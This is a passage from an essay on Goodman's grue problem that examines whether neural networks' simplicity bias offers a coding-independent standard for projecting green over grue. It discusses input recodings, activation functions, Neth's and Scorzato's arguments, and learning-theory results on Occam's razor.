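|---|---|---|---|
| green, before the changeover | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | emerald |
| blue, before the changeover | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | sapphire |
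| green, after | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | none yet |
| blue, after | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | none yet |

All the training stones come from before the changeover, where the codings agree, so the two training files are identical. If both people also use the same architecture, starting weights and training procedure, they end up with the same final weights.

If this network has learned to use only the first bit, it outputs "emerald" for the input (0, 1). In the colour coding, that input represents a green stone, so the mineralogist concludes that green stones will go on being emeralds. In the grue coding, it represents a blue stone, so her colleague concludes that grue stones will go on being emeralds.

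Whatever the network has learned, the mineralogist's forecast for green stones is always her colleague's forecast for blue ones, and vice versa. The two people therefore agree only if the network gives (0, 1) and (1, 1) the same output, and then it no longer uses colour. Leaving the date bit out of the file doesn't help either, because the network then projects green if it receives only *c* and grue if it receives only *g*.

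### Whether networks ignore the date bit

The example assumed that the network ignores an input that never varied in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* by holding one input at one value during training and letting it vary afterwards. They write bits as +1 and −1. With +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR becomes multiplication, so *g* = *c* × *t*. The green rule is then *c* and the grue rule is *c* × *t*, which agree when *t* = +1.

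Any function of such bits can be written as a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. The degree of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies, so *c* has degree 1 and *c* × *t* has degree 2. The researchers hypothesized that gradient descent in common architectures tends towards low-degree functions. They proved this for linear models, and their experiments with fully connected networks and transformers supported it. On this account, the network in the example learns *c*. If the grue rule were true, the network would misclassify every stone examined after the changeover.

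But degree depends on the coding. In the grue coding, the grue rule is the single input *g*, and the colour rule is *g* × *t*, so the two degrees trade places. (So can Lempel-Ziv scores, which depend on the order of the inputs, and the invariance theorem permits such reversals between short rules.)

Not every learner would ignore the date bit. A learner that minimized the sum of the squared coefficients would give *c* and *c* × *t* equal weight and learn ½*c* + ½(*c* × *t*). After the changeover the two terms cancel, so the output is 0 for every stone and the learner makes no forecast. Abbe and colleagues describe the same kind of split in a larger example. The preference for ignoring *t* is therefore a real property of how networks learn, but it applies to whatever inputs the file contains.

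Nor does it always match what people would project. In a later paper, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, considered a network that learns the majority verdict of three voters from records in which the first two never both vote no. The lowest-degree function that fits these records is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃) / 2,

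where +1 is a yes and −1 a no. If the first two voters vote no and the third votes yes, the function gives +1, so the motion passes by one vote to two. The true majority function has degree 3, and this one has degree 2. The researchers proved that three simplified kinds of network learn the lowest-degree function, and found experimentally that one kind of transformer tends to. Very large training steps and some other architectures weaken the tendency.

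With inputs of 0 and 1, there is also a mechanical reason for ignoring *t*. An input that is always 0 during training adds nothing to any unit's total, so gradient descent never changes its weights. They keep their random starting values, and when *t* becomes 1 they add a random amount to each total. If the starting weights are small, this barely affects the output.

### Which recodings make no difference

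Some recodings are harmless. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if its predictions stay the same when all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, are rotationally invariant under ordinary gradient descent if their starting weights favour no direction, as when all the weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero.

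Each unit in the first layer uses the inputs only to compute a weighted sum. If we rotate the inputs and the unit's weights in the same way, the sum doesn't change. The rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones, because the bell curve they are drawn from is the same in every direction. Each step of gradient descent is also rotated in the same way, so the original and rotated networks still match at the end of training.

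In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) list, for different training methods, the recodings that do not change the probabilities of a fully connected network's predictions over random starting weights.

| Harmless recoding | Training method | Starting weights of the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sign of an input | Adam, AdaGrad | symmetric around zero |
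| Reordering the inputs | Adam, AdaGrad | independent draws from one distribution |
| Any rotation or reflection | gradient descent, with or without momentum | independent draws from one bell curve |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | all zero |

Reorderings and sign reversals of the inputs are special cases of rotations and reflections. For Adam and AdaGrad, which set a separate step size for each weight, the guarantee covers only these special cases. So it never matters which column of the file holds the colour, and if the bits are +1 and −1, it doesn't matter which colour gets the +1. If the bits are 0 and 1, swapping them also shifts the inputs, and the guarantee doesn't cover shifts.

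The grue recoding is not in the table. If colour and time are each coded as +1 or −1, the four kinds of stone are the corners of a square. Green stones from before the changeover are at (1, 1), blue ones from before are at (−1, 1), green ones from after are at (1, −1) and blue ones from after are at (−1, −1). The grue recoding leaves the two earlier kinds where they are and swaps the two later ones. This is not a rotation or reflection, because those preserve all distances and the swap increases the distance between the two green kinds from 2 to about 2.8. It is not any other linear map either, because every point in the plane is a combination of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so a linear map that leaves those two points in place leaves every point in place.

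Li and colleagues also show how the geometry affects the forecast. When a learner is unaffected by rotations and reflections, a new case affects its prediction only through that case's inner products with the training cases, which we get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In the colour coding, a green stone from after the changeover has an inner product of 0 with the earlier green stone and −2 with the earlier blue one, so it is more like the green one. In the grue coding, the inner products are −2 and 0, so it is more like the blue one. If these networks have a counterpart of Quine's innate sense of similarity, the input coding supplies part of it.

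Convolutional networks depend on the coding even more. Their pattern detectors look at neighbouring pixels, so scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way gives each detector different combinations. The same scrambling would not change a fully connected network's predictions. Goldblum and colleagues showed that convolutional networks can predict well on tables of data, where the layout means nothing, but the layout still affects their predictions.

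### What indifference to coding costs

If dependence on the coding is a defect, we might look for a learner that depends on it less, but such a learner learns less from the same data.

In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a list of *d* numbers, all 0 except one, which is either +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. Suppose the non-zero number appears in only half of the positions during training. A new example with the number in another position has an inner product of 0 with every training example, whatever its sign. A learner that is unaffected by rotations and reflections of the inputs therefore has to guess the label.

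The researchers also compared networks on images labelled by which of two colour channels was stronger overall. Convolutional networks did consistently better than fully connected ones, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. For a similar task, the researchers proved that the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number.

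Ng found a similar drawback in a simpler learner, logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of the inputs. Only one input was relevant, and there were 100 training examples. With a penalty on squared weights, which makes the learner rotationally invariant, the error quickly approached 50% as the number of irrelevant inputs grew. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, it stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs. That penalty favours rules that use few of the listed inputs, so it helps when the person who chose the inputs included the relevant one. If someone mixed the inputs by a rotation, the advantage would disappear.

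The grue recoding is the extreme case. It leaves the training examples as they were and swaps (0, 1) with (1, 1). A learner indifferent to this recoding would have to give both inputs the same output, so it would make the same forecast for green and blue stones and could not project colour past the changeover. This is a small instance of Titelbaum's theorem, and it agrees with Sterkenburg's conclusion in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions. An invariance test that covers every recoding therefore rules out every useful standard. A defender of the network standard has to limit the test to some recodings and explain why the grue recoding isn't one of them.

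Giving the network both vocabularies does not avoid the choice between them. Suppose each row of the file contains *c*, *g* and *t*. The training rows are then (0, 0, 0) for emeralds and (1, 1, 0) for sapphires. After the changeover, a green stone is (0, 1, 1) and a blue one is (1, 0, 1). Swapping the first two columns leaves the training rows the same and turns the green stone into the blue one. Because the order of the inputs makes no difference to a fully connected network, it is exactly as likely to label the blue stone an emerald as it is to label the green stone one. A particular network may lean one way because of its random starting weights, but on average there is no preference for green over grue.

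### Sensors and clocks

The natural reply is that *g* doesn't belong in the file because no instrument measures it directly from a stone. A light sensor responds to wavelength and gives *c*. To give *g*, it would also need a clock to reverse its output at the changeover.

The grue speaker can't answer this by renaming things. She may describe the ordinary sensor as the one that changes, but only one of the two devices contains a clock. She can still dispute how the device without a clock will behave later, since nobody has yet seen a sensor operate after the changeover. That device has always output 0 for green stones, and so has always output 0 for grue ones. If she projects grue-like predicates for instruments as well as emeralds, she expects it to output 0 for blue stones after the changeover, which would mean it had been a grue detector all along.

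As with Quine's animals, we can conclude by ordinary induction that she is wrong, and this is a good reason to prefer *c*. Engineers didn't leave clocks out of light sensors in order to favour green, so the reply also does fairly well on the independence test. But this reason for preferring *c* comes from what we know about sensors. The network processes a digit in the same way whether or not a clock helped to produce it. Its contribution comes afterwards, when its bias favours *c* alone over *c* combined with *t*.

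### Whether colour depends on being observed

Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, looks for a difference between green and grue that has nothing to do with vocabulary. He considers someone who assigns probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. As with random networks, only these prior probabilities can separate green from grue. Neth makes two assumptions:

1. Sampling is random, so the stones are equally likely to turn up in any order.
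2. Green is observation-independent, meaning that learning which stones are green tells us nothing about when we will observe them.

He proves that any two sequences with the same number of green stones must then have the same probability. The grue hypothesis picks out just one sequence of *n* stones, with *k* green stones followed by blue ones, so its prior probability can be at most 1 divided by the number of ways to arrange *k* green stones among *n* places. If the first five are green, that limit is 1/252 for ten stones, 1/15,504 for twenty and 1/2,118,760 for fifty. The green hypothesis has no such limit, because there is only one way for all the stones to be green.

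A grue speaker might repeat the argument with "grue" in place of "green". Neth answers that random sampling doesn't make grue observation-independent. Suppose you are about to observe two stones in random order, and you are 60% confident that both are blue and 40% confident that both are green. If you learn that a particular stone is grue, you should be 60% confident that it will come second, because a grue stone is green if it comes first and blue if it comes second. Learning that it is green wouldn't change your confidence about its place in the order.

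The grue speaker can still insist that grue is the independent property, but then she has to accept that a stone's colour carries information about when a random sampler will come across it, which Neth says "almost seems like believing in magic". He concludes that speaking the language of grue isn't enough to make someone reason with grue. They also need a further belief about stones and observers, which people can dispute in any language. He leaves open what justifies our own belief that green is the independent property, and allows that this belief may have no objective ground.

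The probabilities with which untrained networks compute different forecasts do not fit this belief. In the 128-day, seven-input example, the grue forecast was 64 green days followed by 64 blue ones. There are about 2.4 × 10^37 ways to arrange 64 green and 64 blue days, so Neth's limit on this forecast's probability is about 4 × 10^−38. But if probability falls as 2^(−K), a random network computes the grue forecast only about 16,000 times less often than the green one, so its probability is many orders of magnitude above the limit. The simplicity bias favours the grue forecast over nearly every other arrangement of the same colours because it is so simple. Neth's reason for preferring green therefore can't explain the networks' preference for it.

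Engineers can make the network treat a stone's colour as independent of its date by leaving the date out of the file. But if the file contains *g*, leaving out the date makes the network treat grue that way instead. The person who prepares the file has to know which property should be independent of the date.

### Simplicity in terms of what people can measure

The point about sensors also underlies Scorzato's condition that a direct measurement must have an unbroken range of error. In the 2026 version of his paper, he considers someone who measures an emerald's colour very close to the changeover. Both the wavelength and the time are slightly uncertain, so the result is a small rectangle on a graph of colour against time. In the language of grue and bleen, the rectangle splits in two, because the stone is grue if the reading came just before the changeover and bleen if it came just after.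 A single direct measurement never gives two separate ranges, such as a room temperature of either about 20 degrees or about 30. Scorzato concludes that people measure grue only indirectly, with a colorimeter and a clock.

Someone could object that a device might measure grue directly. Scorzato considers three ways to build one:

- It could report a range wide enough to cover both pieces, but then it would be less accurate than the colorimeter.
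- It could report a narrower range, but then it would claim more precision than it has.
- It could detect some new physical quantity, but the grue theory would need this quantity in addition to the ordinary ones, because some objects stay green throughout and the theory has to describe them too. This makes the grue theory longer.

He argues that people are largely free to choose which words are basic but not which quantities they can measure directly. Grue and bleen would also be hard to use in practice, because long after the changeover nobody could tell which of the two a green emerald in a drawer was unless someone had recorded when it was first seen.

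The condition relies on the same induction about instruments as the sensor reply, namely that colorimeters will keep working as they do now. Scorzato also grants that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional, within the limits his condition sets. He tests his proposal by checking whether it matches choices that scientists already agree on, which is close to Goodman's own method.

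A network can't apply Scorzato's condition by itself, because someone has already rounded the measurement to a single digit before the network receives *c*, *g* or *t*, and the ranges of error that distinguish green from grue are gone. Engineers could apply the condition for it by giving it only quantities that people measure directly. That would exclude *g* but still leave more than one possible coding. For example, wavelength and frequency both describe light, and both meet the condition, because an unbroken range of one corresponds to an unbroken range of the other. Yet frequency is the speed of light divided by wavelength, so converting between them is not a linear map, and none of the symmetries covers it. In wavelength, green light of 530 nanometres is closer to violet light of 400 nanometres than to red light of 700. In frequency, the same green light is closer to the red. A network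 that had seen only violet and red stones could therefore group a green one with either, depending on whether the engineers gave it wavelengths or frequencies.

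## Whether different networks share one bias, and why

Engineers can give the same data to networks of different designs. The case for a standard that nobody designed assumed that those networks would mostly prefer the same functions. If they don't, a defender of the standard has to say which network's preference counts.

Networks can disagree even on a very small problem. Suppose the file of emeralds and sapphires uses +1 and −1 for the bits, so that before the changeover a green stone is (1, 1) and a blue one is (−1, 1). A green stone examined afterwards is (1, −1), which is the earlier blue stone with both signs reversed. With a bell-shaped activation function, which has the same value at *z* and −*z*, the network can't distinguish these two stones. Reversing the inputs reverses the sign of the total in every first-layer unit, and the activation function cancels the reversal. The network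 therefore labels the later green stone "sapphire", like the earlier blue one, and so projects grue although the file uses the colour coding. With tanh, which changes sign when its input does, the output changes sign too, and the network labels the later green stone "emerald".

Most networks also add an adjustable constant to each unit's total, which breaks the exact symmetry, so researchers have to measure how much ordinary designs differ.

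### Random networks with different components

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared network designs by the functions they compute with random weights. Each network took two numbers between −1 and 1 and returned one number. The researchers recorded its output at 4,096 points on an evenly spaced 64 × 64 grid and drew the outputs as shades of grey. A simple function gives a smooth picture, and a very complex one looks like static.

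They scored each function in three ways. The frequency score treats the picture as a sum of waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by how strong each wave is:

C(*f*) = sum of (strength × frequency) / sum of strengths

A picture made of a wave of frequency 1 with strength 3 and a wave of frequency 5 with strength 1 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2. The polynomial score is calculated the same way, with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves. The compressibility score comes from rounding the outputs to ten levels and applying Lempel-Ziv compression. The scores agreed closely across designs, although an average frequency can't distinguish a mixture of low and high frequencies from a single medium frequency.

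| Simpler random functions | Little effect | More complex random functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | number of units per layer | tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions |
| small weights | size of the added constants | large weights |
| layer normalization | | more layers |
| residual connections | | multiplying units' outputs together |

Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output.

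Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. This is partly because doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the network's output without changing its pattern. In tanh, sine and bell-shaped networks, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. A tanh unit flattens out at −1 and 1, so large weights make it jump between the two, and each further layer adds more jumps. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that widely spread weights weakened the bias in tanh networks.

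The researchers also built a network with no preferred frequency, whose adjustable numbers directly set the strength and position of each wave. With random settings it produced static. When they trained it on 40% of a photograph's pixels, it reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random.

The differences carry over to training. In one test, the inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often. ReLU networks learned only the version with 10. On the other two, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three after the researchers tuned a multiplier that raises the complexity the network is biased toward, and smaller divisors needed a larger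 multiplier. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so a suitable level of complexity is not enough for a network to generalize.

To find where the complexity of trained networks lies, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, while the other networks' functions stayed partly complex. ReLU networks can therefore compute complicated functions, but only with precisely arranged weights.

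The activation function also mattered in a language model. Teney and colleagues ran untrained GPT-2 with new random weights 1,000 times, generating 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The standard design produced fairly simple sequences. Switching to ReLU made them simpler, and tanh or sine made them more complex. Goldblum and colleagues had found that the output of untrained GPT-2 was barely distinguishable from coin flips at 100 symbols. The results may differ partly because Teney and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which removes one source of randomness.

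### The typical function and the two forecasts

Teney and colleagues conclude that networks have no inherent simplicity bias, because each design has its own preferred level of complexity. Their averages describe the typical random network, but Goodman's problem depends on the relative probability of two particular functions, which those averages may not reflect.

Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks with widely spread weights mostly computed complicated functions, yet each of the simplest functions was far more likely than the average function. A design that prefers complexity in the sense of *Neural Redshift* could therefore compute the green forecast more often than the grue one. The averages in *Neural Redshift* don't show whether sine networks do this.

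### Fitting the activation function to the task

If ReLU's bias suits the world in general, changing the activation function should rarely help. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by learning the activation function from data. The function was a line through about 50 adjustable points, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network's weights with the shape fixed, and an outer loop changed the shape to reduce the error on held-out examples. Each round began with new random weights, so that the shape would not depend on one lucky start. The researchers then froze the shape and trained new networks with it in the usual way.

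The gains were slight when small fully connected networks classified images. Starting from ReLU, the method produced something very close to GELU, a smoothed ReLU that is common in language models. Starting from a flat line, it produced wave-shaped functions that performed as well. ReLU therefore suits image classification, but it is not the only activation function that does.

The researchers then changed only the form of the answer. A network normally has one output per category. Now it had to give the category's number, from 0 to 9, as a single value. The images and the categories stayed the same, but ReLU was no longer close to the best choice. These are the test accuracies of networks with four hidden layers:

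| Images | ReLU | Function learned on the same images | Function learned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 76.7% | 79.7% | 57.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 73.9% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.1% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

The gain ranges from about 1 point on clothes to 11 on house numbers. A function that helps with photographs does 19 points worse on digits, so the new functions are not better in general. The networks that did better on this task also computed more complex functions. So how the answers are coded, like how the inputs are coded, affects which bias works.

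On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. The best results came from learning a separate function for each column and applying it before the data entered the network, which amounts to recoding the inputs. Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some tables and at high complexity on others.

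The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, and a single activation function learned on all 22 tasks raised this to 61.5%.

One experiment is close to the grue problem. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to predict the correct label. ReLU networks used only the digit, and they did no better than guessing when only the photograph was informative. Otherwise identical networks with other activation functions, trained on the same images, relied more on the photograph, but with enough training they came to rely mainly on the simpler part. The activation function influenced which of two equally well-supported rules the network projected, but did not determine it alone.

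In a follow-up study, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to transformers. They replaced the activation function and the softmax, the function that sets how much each part of a text draws on the others. Training became two to three times faster on two arithmetic tasks, but few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the standard one. Gains on English and computer code were small but transferred much better. They conclude that the standard transformer is not even a local optimum, meaning that slight changes can improve it.

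### Transformers and recurrent networks

Commonly used designs also differ in their bias. Teney and colleagues report in *Neural Redshift* that Bhattamishra and colleagues, in a 2022 study, found transformers more biased toward simplicity than LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before. The study involved Boolean functions, which have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

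Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on parity. The label was the parity of about half the bits in a string, and the network had to learn which ones. With 20 bits there are 184,756 possible halves. Transformers did better when some labels were wrong but had trouble with long strings even with plenty of data. Fully connected networks did worse with wrong labels but better on long strings, and they kept improving as the data grew.

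Paren attributes the contrast to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network, and only the transformer used weight decay and other safeguards. With large datasets, the transformer also failed to fit its training examples in the time allowed, so slow training explains part of its poor performance.

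A strong simplicity bias can also hurt when labels are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tests transformers on a "trap" function, built so that their preference for simple rules leads them away from the true function when they learn from noisy examples. Because of random variation, a few transformers came much closer to the true function than the rest. Two designs can both favour simplicity but to different degrees, and that can change which rule they learn.

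### Quantum networks

Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, studied designs much further from ordinary networks. A quantum neural network is a quantum computing circuit with adjustable settings. An encoding step must turn a string of bits into a quantum state before the circuit can process it. Pointing compared several encodings by drawing random settings, 100,000 times for five-bit strings, and recording which Boolean functions the circuits computed.

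She used two scores because a function can look simple just because it gives nearly the same answer everywhere. The list 010101… has a short description but contains as many zeros as ones, so a network that merely prefers lists made mostly of one digit will rarely produce it.

| Encoding | What random circuits prefer | What the circuits can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | nothing | every function |
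| ZZ feature map | lopsided lists, and also parity | every function on three bits |
| Random ReLU | lopsided lists | every function on three bits |
| Amplitude | lists with short descriptions | not parity |

Basis encoding gives each string its own state, fully distinct from all the others, so no two strings are more alike than any other two. Pointing proved that a circuit able to compute every function has no bias under this encoding. Such a circuit would compute the green and grue forecasts equally often. Her trained circuits were wrong on about half of the unseen strings.

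Amplitude encoding came closest to the behaviour of ordinary networks, but the circuits could not compute some functions, including at least 5,612 of the 65,536 possible functions of four bits.

Pointing concludes that ordinary networks are inherently biased towards simple functions, whereas a quantum network gets its bias from the encoding. This contrast seems overstated, because she measured ordinary networks using one coding of the strings, and the bias of ordinary networks also changes with the coding.

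### What explains the agreement

Ordinary networks still agree a good deal. The agreement might come from mathematics, from shared parts or from designers' choices, and these explanations predict different things.

If the mathematics of the map from weights to functions explains the agreement, every network that is easy to describe should have the same bias, whatever its parts and whoever chose them. The argument from codewords covers all such networks, but it only sets an upper limit on the probability of complicated functions. A network that computes every function equally often, such as the one basis encoding produces, stays within that limit.

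*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a stronger mathematical result, in which Buzaglo and colleagues proved that wide networks have disproportionately large regions of weight settings for functions that much narrower networks can also compute. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output, much as unused bits can take any values in a random program. A function that needs few units therefore leaves more weights free to vary.

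However, the number of units a function needs depends on the activation function. A single cosine unit can compute parity for strings of any length, because cos(π × number of ones) is 1 when the number is even and −1 when it is odd. With ReLU, a direct construction for seven bits uses seven units, one for each turn in a zigzag line. If the reasoning about free weights carries over to cosine networks, parity would be common in them and rare in ReLU networks. The activation function would then act like the basic vocabulary of a description language. The learned activation functions are consistent with this, since the ones for remainders looked like sine waves. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* leaves open whether networks favour all short programs.

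If shared parts explain the agreement, networks with the same parts should behave alike, and swapping a part should change the bias. *Neural Redshift* supports both predictions. The random fits of Pakman and colleagues, which included a deeper and a wider version of their basic network, also support this explanation. With 600 training images, the typical accuracy of the three designs was 75.0%, 72.9% and 77.1% on digits, and 67.3%, 65.6% and 68.1% on clothes. All three used convolutions, ReLU and two-valued weights, so their similar results are little evidence of a bias common to every network. Mathematical guarantees for networks chosen at random from those that fit the data also often concern networks with particular parts, such as the deep ReLU networks in *Deep lifts* (2026).

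The networks' components do not fully explain the bias, since even the chaotic tanh networks kept some of it. This is the best evidence that some of the bias has a mathematical source that is not specific to the popular components.

If designers' choices explain the shared bias, networks should suit the tasks people used to judge them, and engineers with other needs should choose different components. ReLU was close to the best choice for classifying images, the task that guided much of the field's development, but well short of the best on many tabular datasets and algorithmic tasks. Some engineers train a network to reproduce a single image by mapping each position to its brightness. ReLU networks blur sharp edges, so these engineers switched to sine, bell-shaped or wavelet functions. Teney and colleagues attribute the popularity of ReLU and similar components to a collective search for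 designs that perform well on real data. That search missed some improvements, since the 2026 study improved on the standard transformer with small changes.

The parts that networks share produce most of their common bias. Many networks have those parts because engineers selected for accuracy. This weakens the premise that nobody chose the bias, but it doesn't make the bias a copy of entrenched habits, since nothing suggests that any of the engineers had a preference between green and grue.

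### If every network agreed

Even if better evidence removed all these differences, and a thousand networks of unrelated design made the same forecast from every file, the mineralogist and her grue-speaking colleague would still submit identical training files, as in the XOR example. All thousand networks would project green for her and grue for her colleague. The networks' agreement would show that the result does not depend on a particular design, but it would give neither speaker a reason to adopt the other's coding.

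How dates are coded also matters, even when the network and the meaning of its outputs stay fixed. In the 128-day example, each day was coded in seven binary digits, and the grue forecast was estimated to be about 16,000 times rarer than the green one. The days could instead be coded with 128 input columns, one for each day, with a 1 in that day's column and 0 in the rest. The random weights are drawn the same way for every column, so any two forecasts with the same number of green days are equally probable. Neth's argument then limits the grue forecast's probability to at most about 4 × 10^−38, but this limit does not apply to the green forecast.

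This limit on grue holds in every fully connected network whose first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution, whatever its activation function and number of layers. Whether green does any better than grue depends on the activation function and other details of the network. A ReLU unit never gives a negative output, so the weights in later layers can push the answer the same way on every day at once, and the green forecast can be far more common than the grue one. In a tanh network with no added constants and weights drawn symmetrically around zero, each day's answer is an independent coin flip, so the green forecast is exactly as rare as the grue one.

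All these networks satisfy Neth's condition that a stone's colour carries no information about its date. But if an output of 1 means grue instead of green, the same networks satisfy the condition for grue, and the limit then applies to the green forecast.

Sterkenburg observes in *Solomonoff induction* that a network's prior is "strictly unjustified", and he takes this as a reason to find out what assumptions it contains. Comparing designs helps reveal the assumptions that come from the network's parts. Engineers also have to vary how the data are coded to find the assumptions that come from the coding.

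## Whether favouring simple functions leads to true predictions

Even if every network had the same simplicity bias, using it as a standard of projection would still require a reason to think that simple functions are right more often than complicated ones that fit the same data. Networks predict well on many tasks, but researchers disagree about whether simplicity explains their success.

### An average over every possible outcome

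Suppose the mineralogist has found every emerald so far to be green, and two stones remain, each either green or blue. This table gives the number of correct forecasts that three learners would make:

| Actual colours | Forecast: green, green | Forecast: green, blue | Forecast: blue, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| green, blue | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| blue, green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue, blue | 0 | 1 | 2 |
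| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, the grue speaker predicts as well as the mineralogist, and so would any other learner, because each stone is green in half of the outcomes. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this result to all learners and all training sets.

The average gives the four outcomes equal weight, which assumes that the colours of past emeralds carry no information about the next ones. If the outcomes have different probabilities, the mineralogist's expected score exceeds the grue speaker's by 2 × (P(both green) − P(both blue)). So despite the theorem, a preference for simple forecasts can help, but only if simple outcomes are more probable, and logic alone can't establish that.

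### What learning theory proves

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, assumes that training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same unknown source. It is used to bound the generalization gap, which is the difference between a rule's error on new cases and its error in training.

Suppose someone writes down 1,000 rules before seeing any data. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of cases has a 0.9^100 chance, or about one in 38,000, of fitting 100 examples. The chance that at least one rule on the list is this bad or worse and still fits is therefore below 3%. If one of the 1,000 rules fits all the examples, it will probably do well on new cases.

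In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson writes that a theorem of this kind comes closer to justifying Occam's razor than one might have expected. A list of rules with short descriptions can't contain many rules, since at most 1,023 rules have descriptions of fewer than ten bits, for instance. But the proof uses only the number of rules on the list, so a list of 1,000 rules that each take a million bits to describe has the same guarantee as a list of 1,000 short rules.

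When a class contains infinitely many rules, its capacity replaces the number of rules in the guarantee. Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit data. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't divide any set of four points in every way. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore three. A central theorem states that training error becomes a reliable guide to new cases, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the VC dimension is lower.

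Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that this kind of simplicity belongs to a class of rules and not to the rules in it. They illustrate the difference with the sine curves, sin(α*x*), which have a single adjustable number α and yet infinite capacity. If a rule labels a point + when the curve is above zero and − when it is below, two points already show how this works:

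| α | Label at *x* = 0.1 | Label at *x* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| π | + | + |
| 11π | − | + |
| 101π | + | − |
| 111π | − | − |

Adding the points 0.001, 0.0001 and so on only requires more digits in α. Whatever labels these points have, some sine curve fits them, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will be right at other points.

Capacity does better than description length on the invariance test, because renaming the rules doesn't change which labelings a class can produce. But low capacity doesn't favour green over grue, since a class containing only those two forecasts has very low capacity and both fit every emerald seen so far. A small gap between training error and error on new cases also doesn't make either error small. If a class contains only the rule "every stone is an emerald", its training error will be a good guide to its error on new stones, but both may be large.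 Someone has to choose a class that contains a good rule, and Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that prior knowledge therefore limits how simple the class should be.

### Networks that fit random labels

Large networks do well without meeting the conditions of this theory. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by replacing the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and training ordinary networks on them. Sterkenburg and colleagues summarize the results as follows:

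| Labels | Error in training | Error on new images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | low | low | low |
| random | low | high | high |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels. This counts against the idea that training can reach only a small, low-capacity class of the functions a network could compute, because such a class couldn't have fitted them. They also switched off the usual methods of restraining complexity, such as weight decay, and the networks still predicted well on the original labels. The networks' success therefore can't come from a small class or from giving up some accuracy in training for simplicity.

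Newer explanations of why networks succeed appeal instead to the simplicity of individual functions. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, and training favours some of them. Mingard and colleagues, Wilson, and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin all claim that the favoured functions are simple and that simple functions predict better. Belkin recommends choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly.

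Sterkenburg and colleagues think the last step lacks an argument. In the classical theory, a theorem connects low capacity to a small gap, so the preference for low capacity can reasonably be called a form of Occam's razor. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. They argue that calling such a function "simple" presents a substantial assumption about which functions are good as if it were a familiar principle. Their paper is a preliminary version, and they don't claim to have surveyed every result.

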